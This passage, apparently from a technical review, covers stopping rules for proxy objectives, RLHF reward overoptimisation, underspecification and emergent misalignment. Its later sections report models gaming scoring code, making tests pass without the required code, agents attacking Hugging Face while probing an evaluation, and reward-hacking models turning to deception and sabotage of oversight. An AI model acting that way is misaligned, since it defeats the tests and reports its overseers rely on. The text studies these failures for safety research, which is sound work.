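Weight decay did not make early stopping unnecessary, since even the strongly regularised models did best after 8 or 16 epochs. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut their overfitting coefficient P by about 70%. In the simple version of their law, this multiplies the best number of epochs by about 2.4 if nothing else changes. Because the best number of epochs depends on the weight decay, a developer should tune the two together.

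Strong weight decay may do harm in a run with few repetitions, because Lovelace and colleagues' law predicts that it beats the standard setting only above a certain amount of computation. It also did not help when Kim and colleagues continued pretraining an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Smaller batches, repeated text and an ensemble of eight models raised the average score on three mathematics tests from 30.6% to 40.6%. A single model trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%.

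The strongest evidence for regularisation comes from small datasets. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion unique tokens, about a thousandth of Chinchilla's training text. They predict from fitted curves that the data savings will persist at larger scales, but they describe the fits as noisy.

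## When should optimisation stop if the objective is only a proxy?

Training on a proxy objective should stop when improving the proxy no longer improves what the developer wants. The proxy loss does not show when this happens, even when measured on new data. To find that point, a developer needs either some direct measurements of the real goal or a justified limit on how wrong the proxy can be.

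### Adding the specification gap to the sum

Let L(f) be the population loss of a model f on the proxy objective, and U(f) its population loss on what the developer wants, measured on the same scale. Let inf L and inf U be the lowest values that any model could reach. For the returned model $\tilde f$, adding and subtracting L($\tilde f$) and inf L gives

$$U(\tilde f)-\inf U=\big[L(\tilde f)-\inf L\big]+\big[U(\tilde f)-L(\tilde f)\big]+\big[\inf L-\inf U\big]$$

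The first bracket is the excess risk on the proxy, so it contains the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors. The second is the specification gap. The third is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect when training should stop. If another hour of training lowers L by 0.02 but widens the specification gap by 0.03, the model gets 0.01 worse.

*Critical-State RL* (2026) gives a small example in which training gradually increases a single parameter θ from zero. Written as losses, the proxy is $L = e^{-\theta}$ and the real goal is $U = e^{-\theta} + 0.15\,\theta$, so the specification gap is $0.15\,\theta$.

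| Step | Proxy loss L | Specification gap | Real loss U | Excess of U over its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| 60 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.12 |

The real loss is lowest at θ = 1.90, where $e^{-\theta}$ = 0.15, because the proxy loss is then falling as fast as the gap is growing. The best stopping time is earlier when the proxy is less accurate. Raising the coefficient of the gap from 0.08 to 0.45 moves it from step 22 to step 2.

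The example also includes 400 simulated runs with noisy evaluations. Training stopped after 9.2 steps on average when the stopping rule used the real reward, and after 19.0 steps when it used the proxy. The average real reward was 0.560 with the first rule and 0.547 with the second, compared with 0.449 at step 60. Stopping when the proxy levelled off worked fairly well here, but only because that happened soon after the real reward peaked.

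A developer can bound the damage if the proxy is accurate enough. If L and U differ by at most ε for both the returned model and the best model under U, the last two brackets add up to at most 2ε. Since nobody knows in advance which model training will return, the proxy has to be accurate on every model that training can reach. Uniform convergence similarly requires the training loss to be close to the expected loss on every model, but the largest difference between those losses shrinks as the sample grows, whereas more training examples do not reduce ε if the proxy itself is wrong.

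### Training on human preferences

Nobody can write down a formula for a good reply, so developers of language models often learn one from human choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single score, learns to predict their choices. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that annotators prefer reply a to reply b with probability

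$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the rewards of the two replies. A difference of 1 corresponds to a preference of 73%, and a difference of 3 to 95%.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its replies score highly. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler alternative that leaves the policy unchanged. It generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest score.

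The reward model has approximation, estimation and optimisation errors of its own. Once a policy trains on the reward model's scores, all three become part of the policy's specification gap.

Developers usually measure how far a policy π has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over replies y sampled from π. For best-of-n sampling, the standard formula for this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Many developers subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy close to its starting point, where they expect the reward model to be most accurate.

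### The gold-reward experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the real reward changes as a policy optimises a proxy. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They kept a tenth for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy.

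The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. Let $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$ (not the number of parameters, as in earlier formulas). The gain in gold reward roughly followed

$$G_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad G_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

with different constants α and β for each method. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

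The peaks occur where the derivatives are zero, that is, where α − 2βd = 0 for best-of-n sampling and α − β log d − β = 0 for reinforcement learning.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Distance d at which the whole gain is lost | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

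Whatever the constants, best-of-n sampling loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. (Gao and colleagues label a chart of maximum scores with α/2β, but that is the distance at the peak, not the score.)

The fitted constants appear only in charts, so the values here are invented. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, with a gold reward of 1.25. Reaching that peak takes about 1,400 replies per prompt. Halving β moves the peak to 25 nats, which requires about 200 billion replies per prompt, so a developer with a reward model that good would run out of computation long before overoptimising. For reinforcement learning with α = 0.5 and β = 0.15, the peak is at about 106 nats, with a gold reward of 1.55.

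Random errors in the proxy do not explain the fall in the gold reward. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold reward would rise by half as much as the proxy and never fall. Gao and colleagues suspect that the fall comes mainly from replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer helps.

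Several of their other findings bear on when to stop:

- Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward fell less steeply.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Training for four epochs on 2,000 comparisons did not help, but using 8,000 different ones did.
- A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
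- At a given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without a KL penalty. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, so it worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### What later experiments changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit.

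The KL divergence has proved a poor guide to when to stop. Gao and colleagues had already found that reinforcement learning moves much further in KL than best-of-n sampling for the same gain. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports severe overoptimisation in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, at KL divergences similar to those at which models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters showed no immediate collapse. A developer therefore cannot safely apply a KL limit from one training run to another.

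One remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated from their fitted curve that dividing the optimisation into k rounds, each with a new reward model, should add βd log k to the final gold reward. Half of the predicted benefit of four rounds comes from the second round.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated rounds of reward-model training and policy optimisation, using a policy with 410 million parameters and a gold reward model with 7 billion. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergences. The best method trained each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from its original parameters each time. The gains levelled off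 after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Policies carried over from the previous round often failed to recover if they had already overoptimised. Stopping in time therefore matters more when a developer plans to continue training the same policy.

### How far a given number of comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. The gold rewards of possible replies are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a random fraction p of all replies is relevant to a given prompt. If a policy has a KL divergence of at most K and learns from M comparisons, its average gain is at most

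$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The best of N normally distributed values exceeds their mean by about σ√(2 log N). M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other reply, so moving further from the starting policy cannot raise the limit. With an invented value of p = 0.01, the formula gives:

| Comparisons | Largest useful KL divergence (nats) | Largest average gain |
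|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.6 | 2.3σ |
| 30,000 | 6.4 | 3.6σ |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 4.2σ |
| 3,000,000 | 11.0 | 4.7σ |

More data justifies more optimisation, as in Bottou and Bousquet's analysis, but ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained only 80.3%. Slow, roughly logarithmic growth is therefore well supported in this setting, but its exact form is less certain. The law describes the height of the peak but not the fall after it. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted existing replies, and they leave tests with human annotators and policy training for future work.

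### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a stopping rule that prevents overoptimisation if the developer knows an upper limit on how much the proxy and the true reward disagree. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They study environments with a finite number of states and actions, and describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The average reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of policies. The angle between two directions measures how much the reward functions disagree about which policies are better.

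Suppose the true reward is at most an angle θ from the proxy, and training moves the policy at an angle φ to the proxy. The angle between the move and the true reward is then at most φ + θ, so the true reward is certain to increase as long as φ + θ is below 90°, or equivalently cos φ > sin θ. For a proxy of length 1, cos φ is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance. The developer should therefore stop when this gain falls below sin θ.

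In an invented example, θ = 30°, so the threshold is 0.5. The gain per unit of distance falls during training because the policy reaches the limits of what is possible and must move along them.

| Stage of training | Proxy gain | True gain, worst case | True gain, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.20 | −0.32 | 0.66 |

The rule stops training before the third stage, although more training might have helped. In 30,400 tests in small simulated environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented all of these falls, but it also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

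The guarantee fails if the true angle is larger than the developer assumed. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or from how the reward model learned. They also note that measuring action frequencies in large environments may be resource-intensive and imprecise.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Lukas Fluri and colleagues have proved that low error on validation data does not guarantee low regret when a reward model serves as the proxy. Regret is the difference in true reward between the best policy and the one that training returns. Validation data come from the starting policy, but optimisation changes which replies the policy gives.

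In an invented example, the starting policy gives each of 10,000 replies with equal probability, and their true rewards lie between 0 and 1. The reward model scores 9,999 of them correctly but gives the other, which is worthless, a score of 10. Its average error is 0.001. Best-of-n sampling picks the worthless reply whenever it appears among the candidates, which happens 0.1% of the time for n = 10, about 10% for n = 1,000 and almost always for n = 100,000. A policy trained without a penalty would give this reply every time.

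If the average error were below 0.0001, the worthless reply could not score higher than the best one. A small enough error therefore protects the developer, but how small it must be depends on the probability of the rarest reply. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible replies of just ten tokens, so no realistic validation error could give this protection.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues) describes a related failure, in which a reward model learned alongside one policy is unsuitable for training a new policy from random starting values.

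### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty discourages the policy from giving a rare reply all the time. However, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty may not be enough when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. In that case, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, but a true reward no better than the starting policy's.

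One can construct such a policy by choosing a large t and raising the total probability of replies with an error above t to 1/t. The error adds more than t to the proxy reward of each of these replies, so the average proxy reward rises by about 1 or more. The table gives the KL divergence for a heavy tail, where the probability of an error above t is $t^{-3}$, and for a light tail, where that probability is $e^{-t}$.

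| t | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.0017 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty almost disappears as the errors become more extreme. With the light tail, extreme errors are so rare that making them more likely always takes a substantial KL divergence.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the errors have light tails and are independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit.

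Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, whose scores mostly appeared to have light tails, although one test was ambiguous. If light tails are typical, they do not explain why the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those experiments were not independent of the true reward, because features that earned undeserved proxy reward also made replies worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

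### Penalties that take rare replies more seriously

The chi-squared divergence is a stricter alternative to the KL divergence. Let e(y) be the size of the reward model's error on reply y. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under the new policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] \;\le\; \sqrt{C\cdot\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^2]},\qquad C=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

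The coverage coefficient C is the chi-squared divergence plus 1. It is large when the new policy often gives replies that were rare under the old one. In the example with 10,000 replies, a policy that always gives the worthless reply has C = 10,000. The mean squared error of the reward model is 0.01, so the bound is √(10,000 × 0.01) = 10, which equals the error on that reply.

The KL divergence uses the logarithm of π/π₀, so it depends only weakly on how rare a reply was at the start. Suppose the policy gives the worthless reply only 10% of the time. The KL divergence is then 0.6 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 100. If the reply had been a hundred times rarer at the start, the KL divergence would be only 1.1 nats and the chi-squared divergence about 10,000.

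A chi-squared penalty also works in the heavy-tailed example, where the divergence is about 100 for t = 100 and 10,000 for t = 10,000. But the bound is useful only if the mean squared error is finite. If the probability of an error above t were $t^{-1.5}$, the chi-squared divergence would shrink to about 0.01 at t = 10,000, and this penalty would fail too.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use this idea to change one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They prove that the number of comparisons their method needs to match a given policy depends on that policy's own coverage coefficient. For methods that rely on the KL penalty, the number can depend on the largest coefficient of any policy in the family. Their method can therefore match any policy that the data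 cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly.

The guarantee assumes that annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a bounded true reward. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve the same guarantee for preferences in general. They also describe the overoptimisation they address as a statistical problem, which a better algorithm can reduce by using the same comparisons more cautiously.

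Another approach is to penalise replies that the reward model's training data do not cover. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), a method of this kind avoided overoptimisation at larger KL divergences than those where the ordinary KL penalty failed. This again suggests that how well the data cover a reply matters more than how far the policy has moved.

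### Errors that more comparisons do not remove

To see what more data can achieve, let $\hat r$ be the trained reward model, r the true reward and $\hat r_\infty$ the reward model that the same method would produce from unlimited comparisons of the same kind. Then

$$\hat r-r=\underbrace{(\hat r-\hat r_\infty)}_{\text{statistical}}+\underbrace{(\hat r_\infty-r)}_{\text{systematic}}$$

More comparisons shrink the statistical part but leave the systematic part unchanged.

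Suppose annotators overrate confident replies by 0.5. A correct but hesitant reply has a true reward of 1.0, and a wrong but confident one has a true reward of 0.8. The annotators choose as if the rewards were 1.0 and 1.3, so they prefer the wrong reply 57% of the time. The margin of error on that figure is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 comparisons and about 0.3 with 100,000. The additional data make the estimate more precise, but the reward model still scores the wrong reply higher.

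| Source of error | Do more comparisons of the same kind help? | What else can help |
|---|---|---|
| Too few comparisons | Yes | Caution about replies that the data cover badly |
| Reward model too small | No | A larger reward model |
| Replies that the starting policy almost never gives | Very little | Comparisons of the new policy's replies |
| Systematic mistakes by annotators | No | Better-informed annotators, or checks on real outcomes |

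Experiments with a gold reward model cannot measure the last of these errors, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. If Wolf and colleagues' annotators had kept making such a mistake, the new comparisons in later rounds would not have corrected it.

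The training method can introduce a systematic error as well. Some developers limit extreme values in their estimate of the KL divergence to reduce noise. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) points out that a tighter limit reduces the sampling error but changes the objective, and that more samples do not undo this change.

In practice, the most reliable way to choose a stopping point is to measure the real goal on a small scale. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for best-of-n sampling and two related methods, the expected true reward has at most one peak as optimisation strength increases. A developer can therefore find the best setting with a single calibration, but this requires samples of the true reward or of a trusted substitute, such as a reward model that needs too much compute to use all the time.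 These samples serve the same purpose as validation data in ordinary early stopping. If the substitute shares the proxy's mistakes, the developer will locate the peak in the wrong place.

### Reward hacking in recent models

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Developers now also train and test models on programming problems, where automatic tests can replace the learned reward model. This removes the reward model's statistical error, but having the model attempt more problems does not correct a mistake in the tests.

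In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported that several had scored highly on its tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. The same year, OpenAI researchers reported that a model in training had learned to make programming tests pass without writing the required code. In 2026 METR linked the July attack by OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face to the agents' attempts to find out how an evaluation was scoring them.

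Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves might no longer hold once models could actively manipulate the proxy. A model that discovers a bug in the scoring can suddenly widen the specification gap, and a smooth curve fitted to earlier training may not predict the change. A developer who finds such a bug should fix it and return to a version of the model saved before the model discovered it, since more training on the corrected score may not remove what the model has learned, including any wider misbehaviour.

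## Can models with equal loss differ in how safely they behave?

Models with equal loss can behave very differently on inputs that their training data rarely or never cover. Researchers have found such differences in image classifiers, game-playing agents and language models. In some fine-tuning experiments, stopping early prevented most of the unsafe behaviour and only slightly reduced performance on the task. In others, the unsafe behaviour appeared so early that stopping before it would have left the model half-trained.

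### What an average leaves out

The population risk is an average, so each input counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose two models differ only on inputs with a total probability of one in a million, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. Their population risks then differ by at most one in a million, and a test set of 100,000 examples has about a 10% chance of containing any such input. If these inputs never occur in the distribution, both models can match the best possible predictor on every input that does, in which case approximation, estimation and optimisation error are zero for both.

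Validation data can distinguish between exact minimisers of the training loss that have different population risks. Choosing between models that have equal population risk but differ in safety is harder, because even unlimited data from the same distribution would not help.

In an invented example, the true rule is y = x₁, where x₁ has a mean square of 1. A developer fits y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, but x₂ equals x₁ in every training example, so any weights that add up to 1 give zero population risk. After deployment, the sign of x₂ flips.

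| w₁ | w₂ | Risk before the flip | Risk after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Gradient descent started from zero returns the second model. If the developer adds flipped examples until they make up 2% of the data, only the first model has zero risk. But training then corrects the sum of the weights 49 times as fast as their difference, and the difference affects only the flipped examples. By the time the sum is within 1% of its correct value, the loss has fallen from 1 to 0.017, but the average loss on flipped inputs is still 0.83. A developer who accepts a loss below 0.02 would stop training by then, so early stopping can also leave a dangerous error.

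### Identical training with different results

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from cases where the training data reward the wrong behaviour. In one such case, a skin lesion classifier relied heavily on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect information missing from the image, so even the best predictor for the training distribution would use them, and every well-trained model would share the defect.

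With underspecification, models from the same procedure have different defects. To detect it, D'Amour and colleagues trained each model several times with the same design and data, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random starting values. They then compared the models on three kinds of stress test:

- separate scores for different groups within the data, such as patients with different skin types
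- scores on data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as images with added noise
- pairs of inputs with a small change between them, to see whether the prediction changes when it should not

D'Amour and colleagues found that models with nearly equal test scores differed on the stress tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. This variation suggests that the models did not lose accuracy simply because the new data was harder. The researchers conclude that choices made for convenience, including the step-size schedule, can determine how a model behaves in use without affecting its test score. Their results also suggest that a developer can often require the desired behaviour without giving up accuracy on ordinary test data.

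### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, the same ambiguity can lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

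When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one the reward specified. The reward function was correct, but "move right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in every training level, so more training on those levels could not have distinguished between them.

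An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later experiment in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent used to measure how often agents get the coin by accident. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

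Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In another replication, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

How much variety is necessary in training depends on the task. In a maze where the agent had to reach a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region in the upper right corner. The agent kept heading for the corner until that region was quite large. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for the chests. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which delayed its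 reward without increasing it.

### Emergent misalignment in language models

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a similar effect in language models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. A version fine-tuned on secure code did not. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

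A model that wrote insecure code but otherwise behaved as before could also have fitted the fine-tuning data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues which found that training reaches the broadly harmful solution more easily than the narrow one. A developer cannot tell from the loss on code which of the two they have, because that loss does not measure answers to other questions.

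The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Both obviously wrong and subtly wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, and the subtly wrong advice did so slightly more. Good advice in the same areas did not have this effect.

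The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions used to measure it. Betley and colleagues reported a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions selected after the experiment but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). When Schreiber and Goldstein replicated the experiment with GPT-4o, 7.5% of answers to the eight questions were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. The difference was largest for questions such as "What is your wish?" and almost absent for "I feel bored".

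### When the misbehaviour appears

Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 programming examples. They trained most of the models twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, and compared how they completed 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in both runs, and three more did so in one run.

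They saved checkpoints during the roughly 40 training steps and looked for the last one with no statistically significant difference in alignment between the insecure and secure versions. The table shows how much of the insecure-coding task the model had learned by that checkpoint in each of the seven runs with emergent misalignment.

| Model | Run | Last safe step | Task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
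| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 2 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 2 | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 28 | 87.2% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before the misalignment became detectable. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment results from training for too long. They also cite a study by Arnold and Lörch in which alignment deteriorated last, after the model's style and persona had changed.

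Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice produced much worse results. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after 38.6% of their progress. No model had a safe checkpoint at which it had learned 90% of the task.

Other experiments with bad advice also found early misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and tested it every 25 steps. The misalignment rate jumped as soon as this training began. Turner and colleagues had earlier linked misalignment to a sudden change of direction in the trained parameters. Rao and colleagues saw such a change once, at about step 200, but not in later phases of the experiment, so a developer could not rely on it as a signal to stop.

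Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared misalignment with training loss. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose steadily as the loss fell. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run with both lower loss and better alignment than another. The few differences they found were probably noise, because they shrank as more answers were sampled. For this one model and dataset, models with equal loss were about equally misaligned, and the schedule made no clear difference.

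The training data may explain much of this disagreement. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal representations before fine-tuning to measure how similar 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning data. The more similar a prompt was, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the fine-tuning data and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.73. Most everyday questions resemble requests for advice more than programming tasks. When Li and colleagues rewrote their bad-advice datasets as code, the code versions were on average about half as effective at causing misalignment.

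This fits the timing in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments. Learning to write insecure code changed a model's answers to other questions late in training, while learning to give reckless medical advice changed them early. Li and colleagues note, as a complication, that open-ended prompts leave more room for harmful answers and also tend to be closer to the advice data.

### Does stopping early prevent it?

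Early stopping reduced the misalignment for insecure code without leaving the task half learned, but for medical advice it worked only when training stopped before the model had learned most of the task. Even the results for code are weaker evidence of safety than the table suggests, because a difference can exist without being statistically significant. Schreiber and Goldstein searched backwards from the end of training for the first checkpoint that passed their test, so a checkpoint that passed by chance would count as safe.

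Such a test could miss harmful behaviour that the model has only partly learned. Suppose that a model learns both the task and the harmful behaviour at rates proportional to what remains to be learned of each, but the rate constant for the behaviour is a tenth of that for the task. When the model has learned 93% of the task, it has also acquired 23% of the behaviour. If the constant for the behaviour were half that for the task, the figure would be 74%. Stopping training at that point would prevent the behaviour completely only if it had not yet begun to develop.

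Schreiber and Goldstein also tested early-stopped models with prompts designed to provoke misbehaviour. On these prompts, DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as the version trained on secure code, but Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained insecure model. Stopping early had hidden Qwen3-235B's problem from the ordinary test without removing it.

Some harms also appear too soon for early stopping to prevent them. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, 13 runs scored significantly worse after training on insecure code. In 11 of them, the model had learned at least 93% of the task before its score dropped significantly. In the other two, the last safe checkpoint came when the models had learned 5.9% and 0% of the task.

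OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein reduced the learning rate for GPT-4o to 3% of its default. The model still learned 97.7% of the task, and the difference in alignment between the insecure and secure versions fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, so about a quarter of the misalignment remained.

A developer can also change what the model learns instead of stopping sooner. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that identifies internal features linked to misalignment and discourages the model from strengthening them during fine-tuning. Across six areas, it reduced misalignment by up to 95% without making the model worse at the task. But the misalignment returned with prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers, so a developer who uses this method still has to decide when to stop.

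Another option is to mix safe examples into the fine-tuning data. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that this worked best with examples that an aligned model predicts much better than a misaligned one does. Models trained this way could still learn harmless tasks and narrowly harmful ones.

Developers can also try to repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. Rao and colleagues saw a similar recovery after only 40 examples, but further training on bad advice could misalign the model again when the safe and harmful answers were similar in length. The repair had seemed to protect the model in an earlier test, where the safe answers were much longer.

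All these remedies depend on a test that detects the misbehaviour, and a single score can miss much of it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They used 3,202 test items and left out those on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. Models with almost the same overall misalignment rate often differed greatly in which behaviours had become more common. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, only five of the 15 affected runs showed both general misalignment and reduced truthfulness. A developer who chose a checkpoint using only one of these tests could easily have missed the other problem.

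### Misbehaviour after reward hacking

In the bad-advice experiments, the developer trained the model directly on harmful answers, but reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded incorrect replies. Misalignment and incoherence both increased during training, and all but one of the models eventually reached the highest reward available. To limit incoherence, they evaluated the last checkpoint at which less than 5% of the answers were incoherent. Training for the highest reward would have produced a more misaligned and less coherent model.

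Reward hacking can cause such misbehaviour even when nobody intends to reward harmful replies. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers found that a model that learned to cheat in real programming environments could also begin to deceive and sabotage, as reported in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Wang and colleagues had found a narrower effect in a model that hacked its rewards on real coding tasks. That model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

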